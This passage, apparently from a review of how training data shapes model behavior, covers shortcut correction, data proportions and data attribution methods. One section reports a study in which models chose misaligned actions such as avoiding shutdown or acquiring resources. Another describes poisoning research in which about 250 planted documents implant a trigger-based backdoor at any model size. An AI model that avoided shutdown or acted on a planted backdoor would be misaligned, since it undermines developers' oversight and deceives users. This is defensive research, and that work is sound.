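All these repairs require someone to identify the shortcut first. To balance Waterbirds, a developer must know that background matters and label the background of some pictures. Idrissi and colleagues found that such labels matter most for choosing between trained models. When they chose by average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy averaged across the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

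Some methods search for the groups automatically by treating a first model's errors as probable conflict cases. Just Train Twice repeats the misclassified examples in a second round of training. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, its average worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, only slightly above the 73.5% for ordinary training, and the researchers still used group labels to choose the settings. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues also examined, retrains the last layer with weights proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first model gave the correct label and γ is an adjustable constant. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95.

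Methods that give extra weight to the examples a model gets wrong can fail if the data contain no cases where the shortcut and the intended rule disagree, because a model that uses the shortcut then makes no errors that reveal it. They can also fail if many of the errors come from wrong labels, because those labels then get extra weight. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead rescales a network's features before training a linear classifier on them, which could reduce the advantage of cues that are merely more available.

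The groups don't have to be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training. But five yes-or-no attributes and two labels make 64 groups, and each additional attribute doubles the number.

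Balancing one attribute can also leave related cues in place. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports that image models can still show gender bias after training on balanced data. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but the women appear beside a stove more often. A model could still associate stoves with women, because the dataset is balanced for gender and activity but not for the objects in the picture.

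### How many examples each group should have

When nobody has identified a shortcut, developers can still aim for training data with broad coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested this approach on US census data, using nine facts about each person to predict the logarithm of income. They trained two linear models, each on a sample of 31,306 people. The first sample matched the makeup of California's working population, while the second, designed for coverage, overrepresented people with unusual combinations of characteristics.

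On other Californians, the model trained on the miniature had a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost the same as the 0.7912 from a training set five times as large. The model trained on the coverage sample had a 5% higher error, at 0.8321. But in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model's error was 4% lower on average, and it was lower in 41 of the 50 places. A second coverage sample, chosen by a different method, raised the error in California by only about 1%.

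The miniature sample worked better for the population it copied, and the coverage sample usually worked better elsewhere. A linear model with nine inputs can't fit every person, so the mix of people in the training data affects which errors it makes. This result may not hold for a network that can fit everyone.

A miniature need not be best even for its own population. Rolf and colleagues model the error in group g as

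error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks with more examples from the group itself, the second shrinks with more examples from anywhere, and the third remains however much data there is. If the groups differ only in size, the training set with the lowest average error gives small groups more than their share of the population.

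Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, the training set has 1,000 examples, and the error in each group is 10/n_g, where n_g is the number of examples from that group and other terms are ignored. A sample that matches the population has 100 examples from the small group and 900 from the large one. The errors are then 10% and 1.1%, and the population average is 2.0%. With 250 and 750 examples, the errors are 4% and 1.3%, and the average falls to 1.6%. More generally, if the error in every group is proportional to 1/n_g^p with the same constant, the average is lowest when n_g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(1+p)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. Here p = 1, which gives the small group a quarter of the training set.

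If answers varied equally in both groups, the best sample for a survey of the same population would match the population's proportions. Errors in different groups can cancel out in a survey average, so each group's contribution to the variance is multiplied by the square of its population share. A model's errors don't cancel this way, so each group's error rate is multiplied by the share itself. The small group therefore matters more in training than in the survey.

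Rolf and colleagues also show that choosing the weights and each group's share of the sample together can give a lower-variance estimate of the same weighted loss than weighting a poorly allocated sample. In their experiments, weighting helped underrepresented groups, but the dataset's composition influenced accuracy most consistently.

More recent work on pretrained models finds that a group's share of the fine-tuning data sometimes makes no difference to accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text models on sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not any appeared in its fine-tuning data. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included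 none of them. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

Alloula and colleagues propose that the benefit of rebalancing depends on how well the pretrained model's internal representations separate the groups. Suppose that, for pictures with the same label, the distributions of two groups' representations differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Then the accuracy of any new last layer on that label can differ between the groups by at most ε. When ε is small, changing the mix of groups in the training data therefore cannot help one group much more than the other. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, this means that a group's own examples improve its accuracy little more than other groups' examples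 do. The proof covers only last-layer training, but in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, sensitivity to the mix was also correlated with this separation.

Much of the evidence on correcting shortcuts still comes from ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards. Hill and colleagues used only these two architectures in 2025. Alloula and colleagues used their measure to choose fine-tuning data for two larger vision-language models, but this addresses which groups need more examples, not whether balancing removes a shortcut. Balancing is also difficult for large language models because their training text rarely has labels for the groups a developer would need to balance.

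## Do models learn in proportion to what their data contain?

Even without group labels, researchers can search a language model's training text for a fact, phrase or topic, count the matches, and check whether the model's behavior follows the counts.

There is a good reason to expect that it will. In pretraining, the loss for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that a phrase continues with "was" in 80% of its occurrences and with "is" in the other 20%. If the model gives "was" the probability p and "is" the rest, its average loss is

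−0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

This comes to 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.54 at p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.50, when p = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities toward the proportions in the text.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that the tense the OLMo 2 models preferred for each year followed the distribution of tenses used with that year in the training text. The researchers measured this distribution by counting how often words such as "was", "is" and "will" appeared in the same sentence as "in" and a particular year.

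*The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, a post by an OpenAI employee writing as jbetker (2023), concludes that large enough models trained for long enough on the same dataset all converge to the same point, whatever their architecture. He writes that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else." He bases this on his impressions from nearly a year of training image and text generators, and gives no measurements. The PolyPythias runs described earlier support the claim in part, since models from different seeds had similar benchmark scores but often disagreed on individual questions. Even if the claim were exactly right and the same data always produced the same model, a topic with twice the share of the data need not have twice the effect.

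### Facts and the documents that mention them

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared how often models answered factual questions correctly with how many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, was right 25% of the time on questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of the time on questions with about 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, but not in proportion, since it was only a little more than twice as high with a thousand times as many documents.

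Kandpal and colleagues found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that models don't do poorly on rare facts simply because the questions are harder. They also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had few. The document counts are rough, however, because only a third of the 300 matching documents checked contained enough information to answer the question.

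In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller edits. The developers of OLMo 2 published early versions of the models and the exact order of the training text, so the researchers could go back to a point in pretraining, edit the next batch of documents and train on it again. They chose facts that link two names, such as France and Paris, and that the model had first learned from that batch.

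Replacing every document that contained both names changed at most 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name changed 17% to 44% of the batch and stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. Adding documents with both names made the model learn facts earlier.

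Documents that mention both names therefore explain only part of the model's recall. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model might also draw on earlier batches, or on chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar result in Persian. A model still recalled many facts after the researchers removed every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the object. Removing a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy, so the content of the missing text mattered more than its quantity.

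The method also works for social associations. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. After retraining, the models were less likely to match pronouns to professions by stereotype.

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organizations throughout the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. A model with 3 billion parameters then answered 3.8% of factual questions from memory, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on the original text. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the procedure also puts placeholders into the test questions, and no model can answer a question such as "Where was PERSON184 born?"

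The model also improved at a different task, which would have been hard to predict by counting the reading exercises in the data. Cohen and colleagues found that its accuracy at answering one set of questions from a supplied passage rose from 22.1% to 26.9%. Corrupting the text in other ways, such as masking random words, produced only marginal gains. Removing the names made memorized facts useless for prediction, so the model relied more on the text it was given.

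### Variety in image collections

The image-text model CLIP is another strong example of the importance of data. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers whether the difference comes from the size of the training set, its composition, the captions used in training, the written prompts used in testing, or the loss function.

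A better model usually does better on every test, so they needed a measure that allows for overall accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score.

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on a new test minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score, based on a curve fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. If models that score 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on the new test, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new test has an effective robustness of 6 points.

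To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The two were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as the original CLIP. They then used a more varied collection of about 15 million Flickr pictures. They trained one model on the pictures and captions together, and another on the pictures alone, followed by a short stage with labels taken from simple word matches in the captions. The models scored 37.9% and 35.7% on ImageNet, respectively, and had similar effective robustness.

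The prompts and the loss function did not explain CLIP's advantage either. Earlier experiments had ruled out the size of the training set, because training on a random subset of the same pictures lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. That left the composition of the training set as the main cause.

This supports jbetker's emphasis on data, but not the idea that a sample should be a miniature. A random subset roughly keeps the original proportions, and a larger one usually matches them more closely, yet size made no difference to effective robustness. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to more diverse pictures, which is closer to coverage than to a miniature. But they did not vary diversity on its own, so their experiments do not identify which kinds of picture were responsible.

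### Stories about AI

Pretraining text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including fiction about machines that turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI.

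The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. The aligned action was the one developers would want, while the misaligned action served goals such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated documents about AI systems in similar situations, averaging about 2,800 documents for each of the two actions. They held out the other 1,503 questions. In the last two versions below, the generated documents made up about 1% of the training text.

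| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The amount of text does not predict the size of these effects. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and replacing those documents reduced misaligned choices by 14 points. Adding about 1% of new text about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 points. Adding the same amount of text about misaligned AI increased them by 6 points on questions with matching documents and had no effect on the others.

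Choosing at random would score 50%, so the first and third models were not far from guessing. The fall to 9% is much harder to attribute to chance. The documents about aligned AI explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so they dealt with the same choice as the questions. Removing text about AI left the model with almost no examples of such choices. The improvement also carried over to the held-out questions, although the same language model wrote both sets in the same two-choice format.

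Much of the effect survived later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a standing instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen the documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. But the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the model trained on unaltered text, though it had done worse before fine-tuning.

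The timing of the data also mattered. In another version, documents about aligned AI appeared only in the last 1% of pretraining, where they made up half the text. This took about a tenth as many tokens as spreading them throughout. After fine-tuning, the two versions chose misaligned actions 15.2% and 13.2% of the time. Unlike a sample mean, which doesn't depend on the order of the data, a network's parameters can depend heavily on the data it was trained on last.

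Each condition had only one pretraining run, so small differences between the models could come from the random seed. The models were also far smaller than today's leading systems, and their fine-tuning did not include the reinforcement learning that is now common. Choosing between two written options is a limited test of how a model would act over a long task.

### Learning a phrase without examples

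English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model needs direct examples of this construction to learn it. A search of their training text, which had about 100 million words, found the construction 2,448 times, in 0.02% of the utterances.

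To pass a test item, a model had to rate a correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full text passed about 70%. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 examples of the construction from the text and trained new models, which still passed 47%.

They also replaced the real examples with phrases in an invented order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that text scored 37% on an equivalent test of the invented order. Models therefore learned more about a real construction that was absent from their training data than about an invented one that appeared in it thousands of times.

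The likely reason is that the real construction resembles others in English, such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time", which treat a plural quantity as a single unit. Removing these as well, about 63,000 cases in all, lowered the probability that models gave to the unseen construction. Removing much more random text had less effect. Direct examples still helped, and the related ones mattered less when direct examples were present. Models trained on the half of the examples with more varied words also generally did better on new phrases than models trained on the more repetitive half.

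*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for tracing behavior to training examples, reviews conflicting findings on whether models learn from such indirect evidence. Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of other constructions from training text and also found that models could learn them indirectly. Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into training text, and their models learned how to use the words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

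Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that leftover word patterns may explain some of the success in the removal experiments. The simplest version of this explanation does not fit Misra and Mahowald's data, because models that used only sequences of two or four words scored 0% on the test. Misra and Mahowald also checked whether examples their search missed could explain the result. Deliberately leaving 300 examples of an invented order in the text made almost no difference to the scores. Still, 47% is well below 70%, so related examples only partly replaced the direct ones.

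### Planted documents

Within one dataset, a fact that appears in ten times as many documents as another also has ten times the share of documents. To separate count from share, researchers have to vary the size of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) did this, in a collaboration that included the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

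"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments that pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In fine-tuning experiments too, the number of planted examples, rather than their share of the data, predicted the effect.

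A share this small could not noticeably change a survey average. In a survey of a million people, 0.00016% of the answers is fewer than two. If that many changed from no to yes, the estimated percentage would rise by 0.00016 points, about 1/300 of the survey's sampling error. Moving the average by a full point would require changing 1% of the answers, however large the survey was.

The contrast is less strange if one looks only at text that contains the trigger. Planted documents make up essentially all of that text, whether the collection is small or large. The loss pushes the model toward the proportions that follow a particular phrase, much as a survey's estimate for one town depends on the people interviewed there, and interviews elsewhere do not dilute it. But the model also needed enough examples, since 100 planted documents failed even though they too made up nearly all the text with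 the trigger.

Anthropic cautions in its summary that the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Training on further clean text also weakened a backdoor somewhat.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples to training data can make a planted behavior appear. In one harmless case, a model fine-tuned only on the planted examples never showed the behavior. After the researchers added twenty times as many clean examples of the same kind, it appeared in 72% of responses to the trigger. When they kept the total number of examples fixed, the effect was strongest with 30% planted examples and vanished when the data were all clean or all planted. If the behavior simply increased with the share of planted examples, it would have been strongest when all the examples were planted.

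Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide contrast. If every example combines the same task with the same trigger, the data do not show which of the two the behavior goes with. Clean examples of the task without the trigger show that it goes with the trigger. A photograph of a cow on sand similarly helps a classifier that has only seen cows on grass to separate the animal from the background, but the clean examples help the model learn a rule its developers do not want. The clean examples had to resemble the planted ones closely, and unrelated data weakened the effect.

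### Share, count and related examples

The best predictor differs from case to case.

| What the model learned | Best predictor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which tense goes with a year | Share within that context | *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* |
| Facts about named things | Count of documents mentioning both names, with diminishing returns, plus related documents | Kandpal and colleagues; Nadkarni and colleagues |
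| Robust image recognition | Composition of the training set, probably its variety | Fang and colleagues |
| Choices as an AI assistant | Presence and timing of documents about similar choices | Tice and colleagues |
| A rare construction | Related constructions, together with direct examples and their variety | Misra and Mahowald |
| A simple backdoor | Count of planted documents | Souly and colleagues |
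| A behavior tied to a trigger | Planted examples together with similar clean ones | Clarke and colleagues |

A pattern's share of the data best predicts what a model learns when the model has seen many examples of a context and only has to reproduce how they usually continue. When examples are few, their number matters more than their share, because the model has to see something often enough to learn it at all. Related examples matter most when the model is tested on something its data don't directly show, as with the unseen construction. A developer who knows only that a topic makes up 1% of a dataset therefore lacks most of what they need to predict what a model will learn about it.

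## How can a behavior be traced to the training examples behind it?

Data attribution starts with something a trained model does, such as labeling a cow on a beach as a camel, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. By contrast, researchers who measure the effect of a fact or phrase by deleting it must first guess what to delete.

The ideal experiment is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one example, trains a new model on the rest, and compares the two models. If the behavior of interest is the loss on a test picture, then

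influence = loss after training without the example − loss after training with it.

A positive value means the example helped, because the loss is higher without it. Scoring 10,000 photographs this way takes 10,000 extra training runs, and a language model's training text contains far more documents. Sindlinger and colleagues call the experiment infeasible for large language models, so researchers try to estimate its result without retraining.

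### From removing an example to reweighting it

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed the influence function from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual observations can change an estimate. The statistician Frank Hampel described it in 1974. One changes an example's weight by a tiny amount, rather than removing the example, and calculates how the best-fitting parameters respond.

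Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples and θ̂ the parameters that minimize it. If example z gets a small extra weight ε, the new parameters θ_ε minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Write Δ for the shift from θ̂ to θ_ε. When the shift is small, the slope of R at the new point is about ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. Ignoring products of ε and Δ, which are both small, leaves

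HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then shift by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this shift by the slope of the test loss gives the change in that loss:

influence ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The estimate can be checked by hand for a sample mean. Suppose 100 of 400 people in a survey cycle to work. Each cyclist has x = 1 and everyone else has x = 0, and the loss is ½(x − θ)², whose average is smallest when θ is the mean, 0.25. The gradient for one person is θ − x and the Hessian is 1, so removing that person should change the mean by (0.25 − x)/400, their distance from the mean divided by n. For a cyclist, this is −0.1875 percentage points. The exact change is 99/399 − 100/400, or −0.1880 points, because the exact formula divides by n − 1 instead of n. In a sample of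 four people with one cyclist, the estimate would be −18.75 points and the exact change −25.

Survey statisticians use the same influences to estimate variance. Squaring each of the 400 people's influence on the mean, adding the squares and taking the square root gives 2.2 percentage points, which matches the usual formula for the standard error. The method is most useful for complicated estimates that have no such formula.

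### What each part of the formula does

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) shows in which direction, and how strongly, the training example pulls on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example the model already predicts confidently and correctly. The test example's gradient shows which parameter changes would affect the loss on that example. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, whose loss rises faster for some parameter changes than for others.

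In the two-parameter model of cows and camels, this resistance affects how far each picture moves the weights. Suppose background and shape agree in 90% of the pictures and the loss is half the squared error. The curvature is then 1.8 in the direction that raises both weights and 0.2 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. A cow on grass pulls the weights in the first direction, and a cow on sand pulls them in the second. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each pull by the curvature in its direction. If the two pictures have gradients of the same size, the cow on sand moves the weights nine times as far, because few other pictures constrain the difference between the two weights.

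Koh and Liang tested the parts of the influence function formula on a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training picture of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test picture of a 7, although many of them actually did harm.

If background and shape always agreed, the second curvature would be zero and H would have no inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This keeps the formula finite but changes what the formula estimates.

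### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using methods that need only its product with a vector. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that such methods can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

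Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which handles each layer separately and so ignores curvature that involves several layers at once. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a combination of two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two tables have 2 million in total. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older methods and orders of magnitude faster, which made the calculation possible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues still left out some types of layer and could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

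A cheaper family of methods compares gradients and ignores curvature. One step of gradient descent on example z, with step size η, lowers the loss on a test example by about η times the dot product of their two gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes how TracIn, a well-known method, adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

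score(z) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z_test, θₖ).

Some variants use the angle between the gradients instead, so that long answers do not dominate just because their gradients are large. TrackStar adds a rough correction for curvature. Without one, the score does not account for how later training weakens or strengthens the effect of an earlier step.

Unrolled differentiation follows that effect through the run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a recursion. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters respond to a reduction in the weight of z. If every step uses the whole training set, then apart from a factor of 1/n, each step updates r to

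(I − ηH)r + η∇L(z, θ),

where I leaves r unchanged. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each later step multiplies an earlier effect by 0.9, so about 35% of it remains after ten steps. If z keeps contributing and the parameters have settled, r approaches H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), the same expression as in the influence function.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this kind of derivative exactly for a whole training run by working backward through its saved states. One backward pass scores every training example for one test example, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Each further test example needs another pass. But because differentiation is linear, a single pass can also score the training examples for a weighted combination of test examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026)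 uses such combinations to approximate the scores for many test examples with fewer passes.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the weights of the examples does not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps can help, but the scores then leave out the data used in those steps.

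Datamodels use actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit an equation such as

predicted output = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢwᵢ,

where wᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βᵢ estimates the effect of including that example. This requires no assumptions about curvature or the path of training. But it needs many training runs, and it reduces the training set to a sum of separate effects.

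### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers can test any of these methods by removing a group of examples and retraining. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw several random subsets to remove, use the method to predict the test loss after each removal, and retrain to measure the actual loss. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the subsets fall in the same order on both and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance. With five subsets, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise correct order gives 0.9. Because the score depends only on order, a method that overstates every effect tenfold can still score 1.

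Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC, a method for predicting how removing training examples changes a model's outputs. When they removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because it uses a straight-line approximation that gets worse further from the original training set.

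MAGIC is harder to apply to long training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step back through training. Even at 0.4%, that would multiply it by about 10⁵³, but the usual 32-bit number format only holds values up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the derivative's size fixed the overflow, but the predictions still scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

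Over windows of 100 steps, the same method scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on a 152-million-parameter model, while comparing gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero. MAGIC's results therefore support using it for short stretches of training, including some fine-tuning, but not yet for tracing a behavior through a whole pretraining run.

Estimates can also fail because they assume the wrong training procedure. Many methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version for AdamW and compared its estimates with the results of retraining with an example left out of a single step. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, the AdamW version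 raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Large steps and long runs remained difficult because small errors in the approximation accumulate.

### What influence functions estimate

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a neural network. Koh and Liang tested a network that broke both assumptions and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they checked only the 100 most influential examples and retrained from the finished parameters rather than from scratch.

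In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found much worse agreement in larger networks. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three other calculations. The table gives rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting values | Retraining from the finished parameters | Local response function |
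|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.23, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent for that.

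The last column uses what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. It asks which parameters would minimize

average change in predictions − ε × loss on the removed example + (λ/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters,

where the first term measures how far predictions on the training set have moved from those of the finished model. Minimizing the whole expression makes the model worse on the removed example while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Influence functions approximate this well, so Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates give accurate answers to a different question from the one people thought they were asking.

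They argue that this question is often more useful. If training stopped early, retraining from the finished parameters changes the model partly through the extra training, regardless of which example was removed. And to find wrong labels, it is enough to know which examples strongly affect the finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the response function as an alternative.

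The reply is less convincing for a developer who wants to know why training produced one rule and not another. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, because the estimates cover only models close to the finished one. For a classifier that relies on grass, influence functions can identify pictures that slightly strengthen or weaken that reliance, but they can't show whether different data would have led the classifier to learn the animal's shape from the start.

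### Randomness between runs

The results of leave-one-out retraining also vary with the random seed, which can make the effect of removing a document hard to measure. Suppose removing a document raises a test loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Estimating the effect with a standard error half its size would take 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it.

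Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore describe leave-one-out as noisy rather than broken. They propose predicting how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions much more variable, an effect that comparing averages would mostly have missed.

Influence functions can be justified even when the loss has many minima. If the step size shrinks suitably and training settles into a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. The convergence theorem needs further technical conditions, and large language models are rarely trained until they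 settle into a minimum.

Training data can leave a behavior underspecified when the model has flat directions, meaning changes to its parameters that don't affect the training loss. In the cow-and-camel model, where every training picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, the random starting values determine the answer for a cow on sand. No training picture has any influence on that answer, so an attribution method that identified a responsible picture would be wrong.

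Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, holds the randomness in training fixed. It estimates how one particular run, with its own starting values and order of examples, would have turned out with different data. In principle, averaging these estimates over many random seeds also shows what training would do on average.

However, the scores from one run may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers and found rank correlations between runs of −0.01 to 0.09. Broader patterns, such as which kinds of data had the most extreme scores, did recur. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and another gradient method called TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the data were shuffled differently. *Small edits, large models* (2026) uses several seeds with MAGIC for this reason and warns that internal checks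 on a single run may not reveal the noise.

### Groups of examples

Most questions about training data concern groups, such as all the pictures from one hospital or all the stories about robots. The standard method estimates a group's influence by adding up the influences of its members. This estimate can be wrong even for a sample mean. Removing all 100 cyclists from the sample of 400 lowers the share of cyclists by 25 points, but their estimated influences add up to only 18.75 points.

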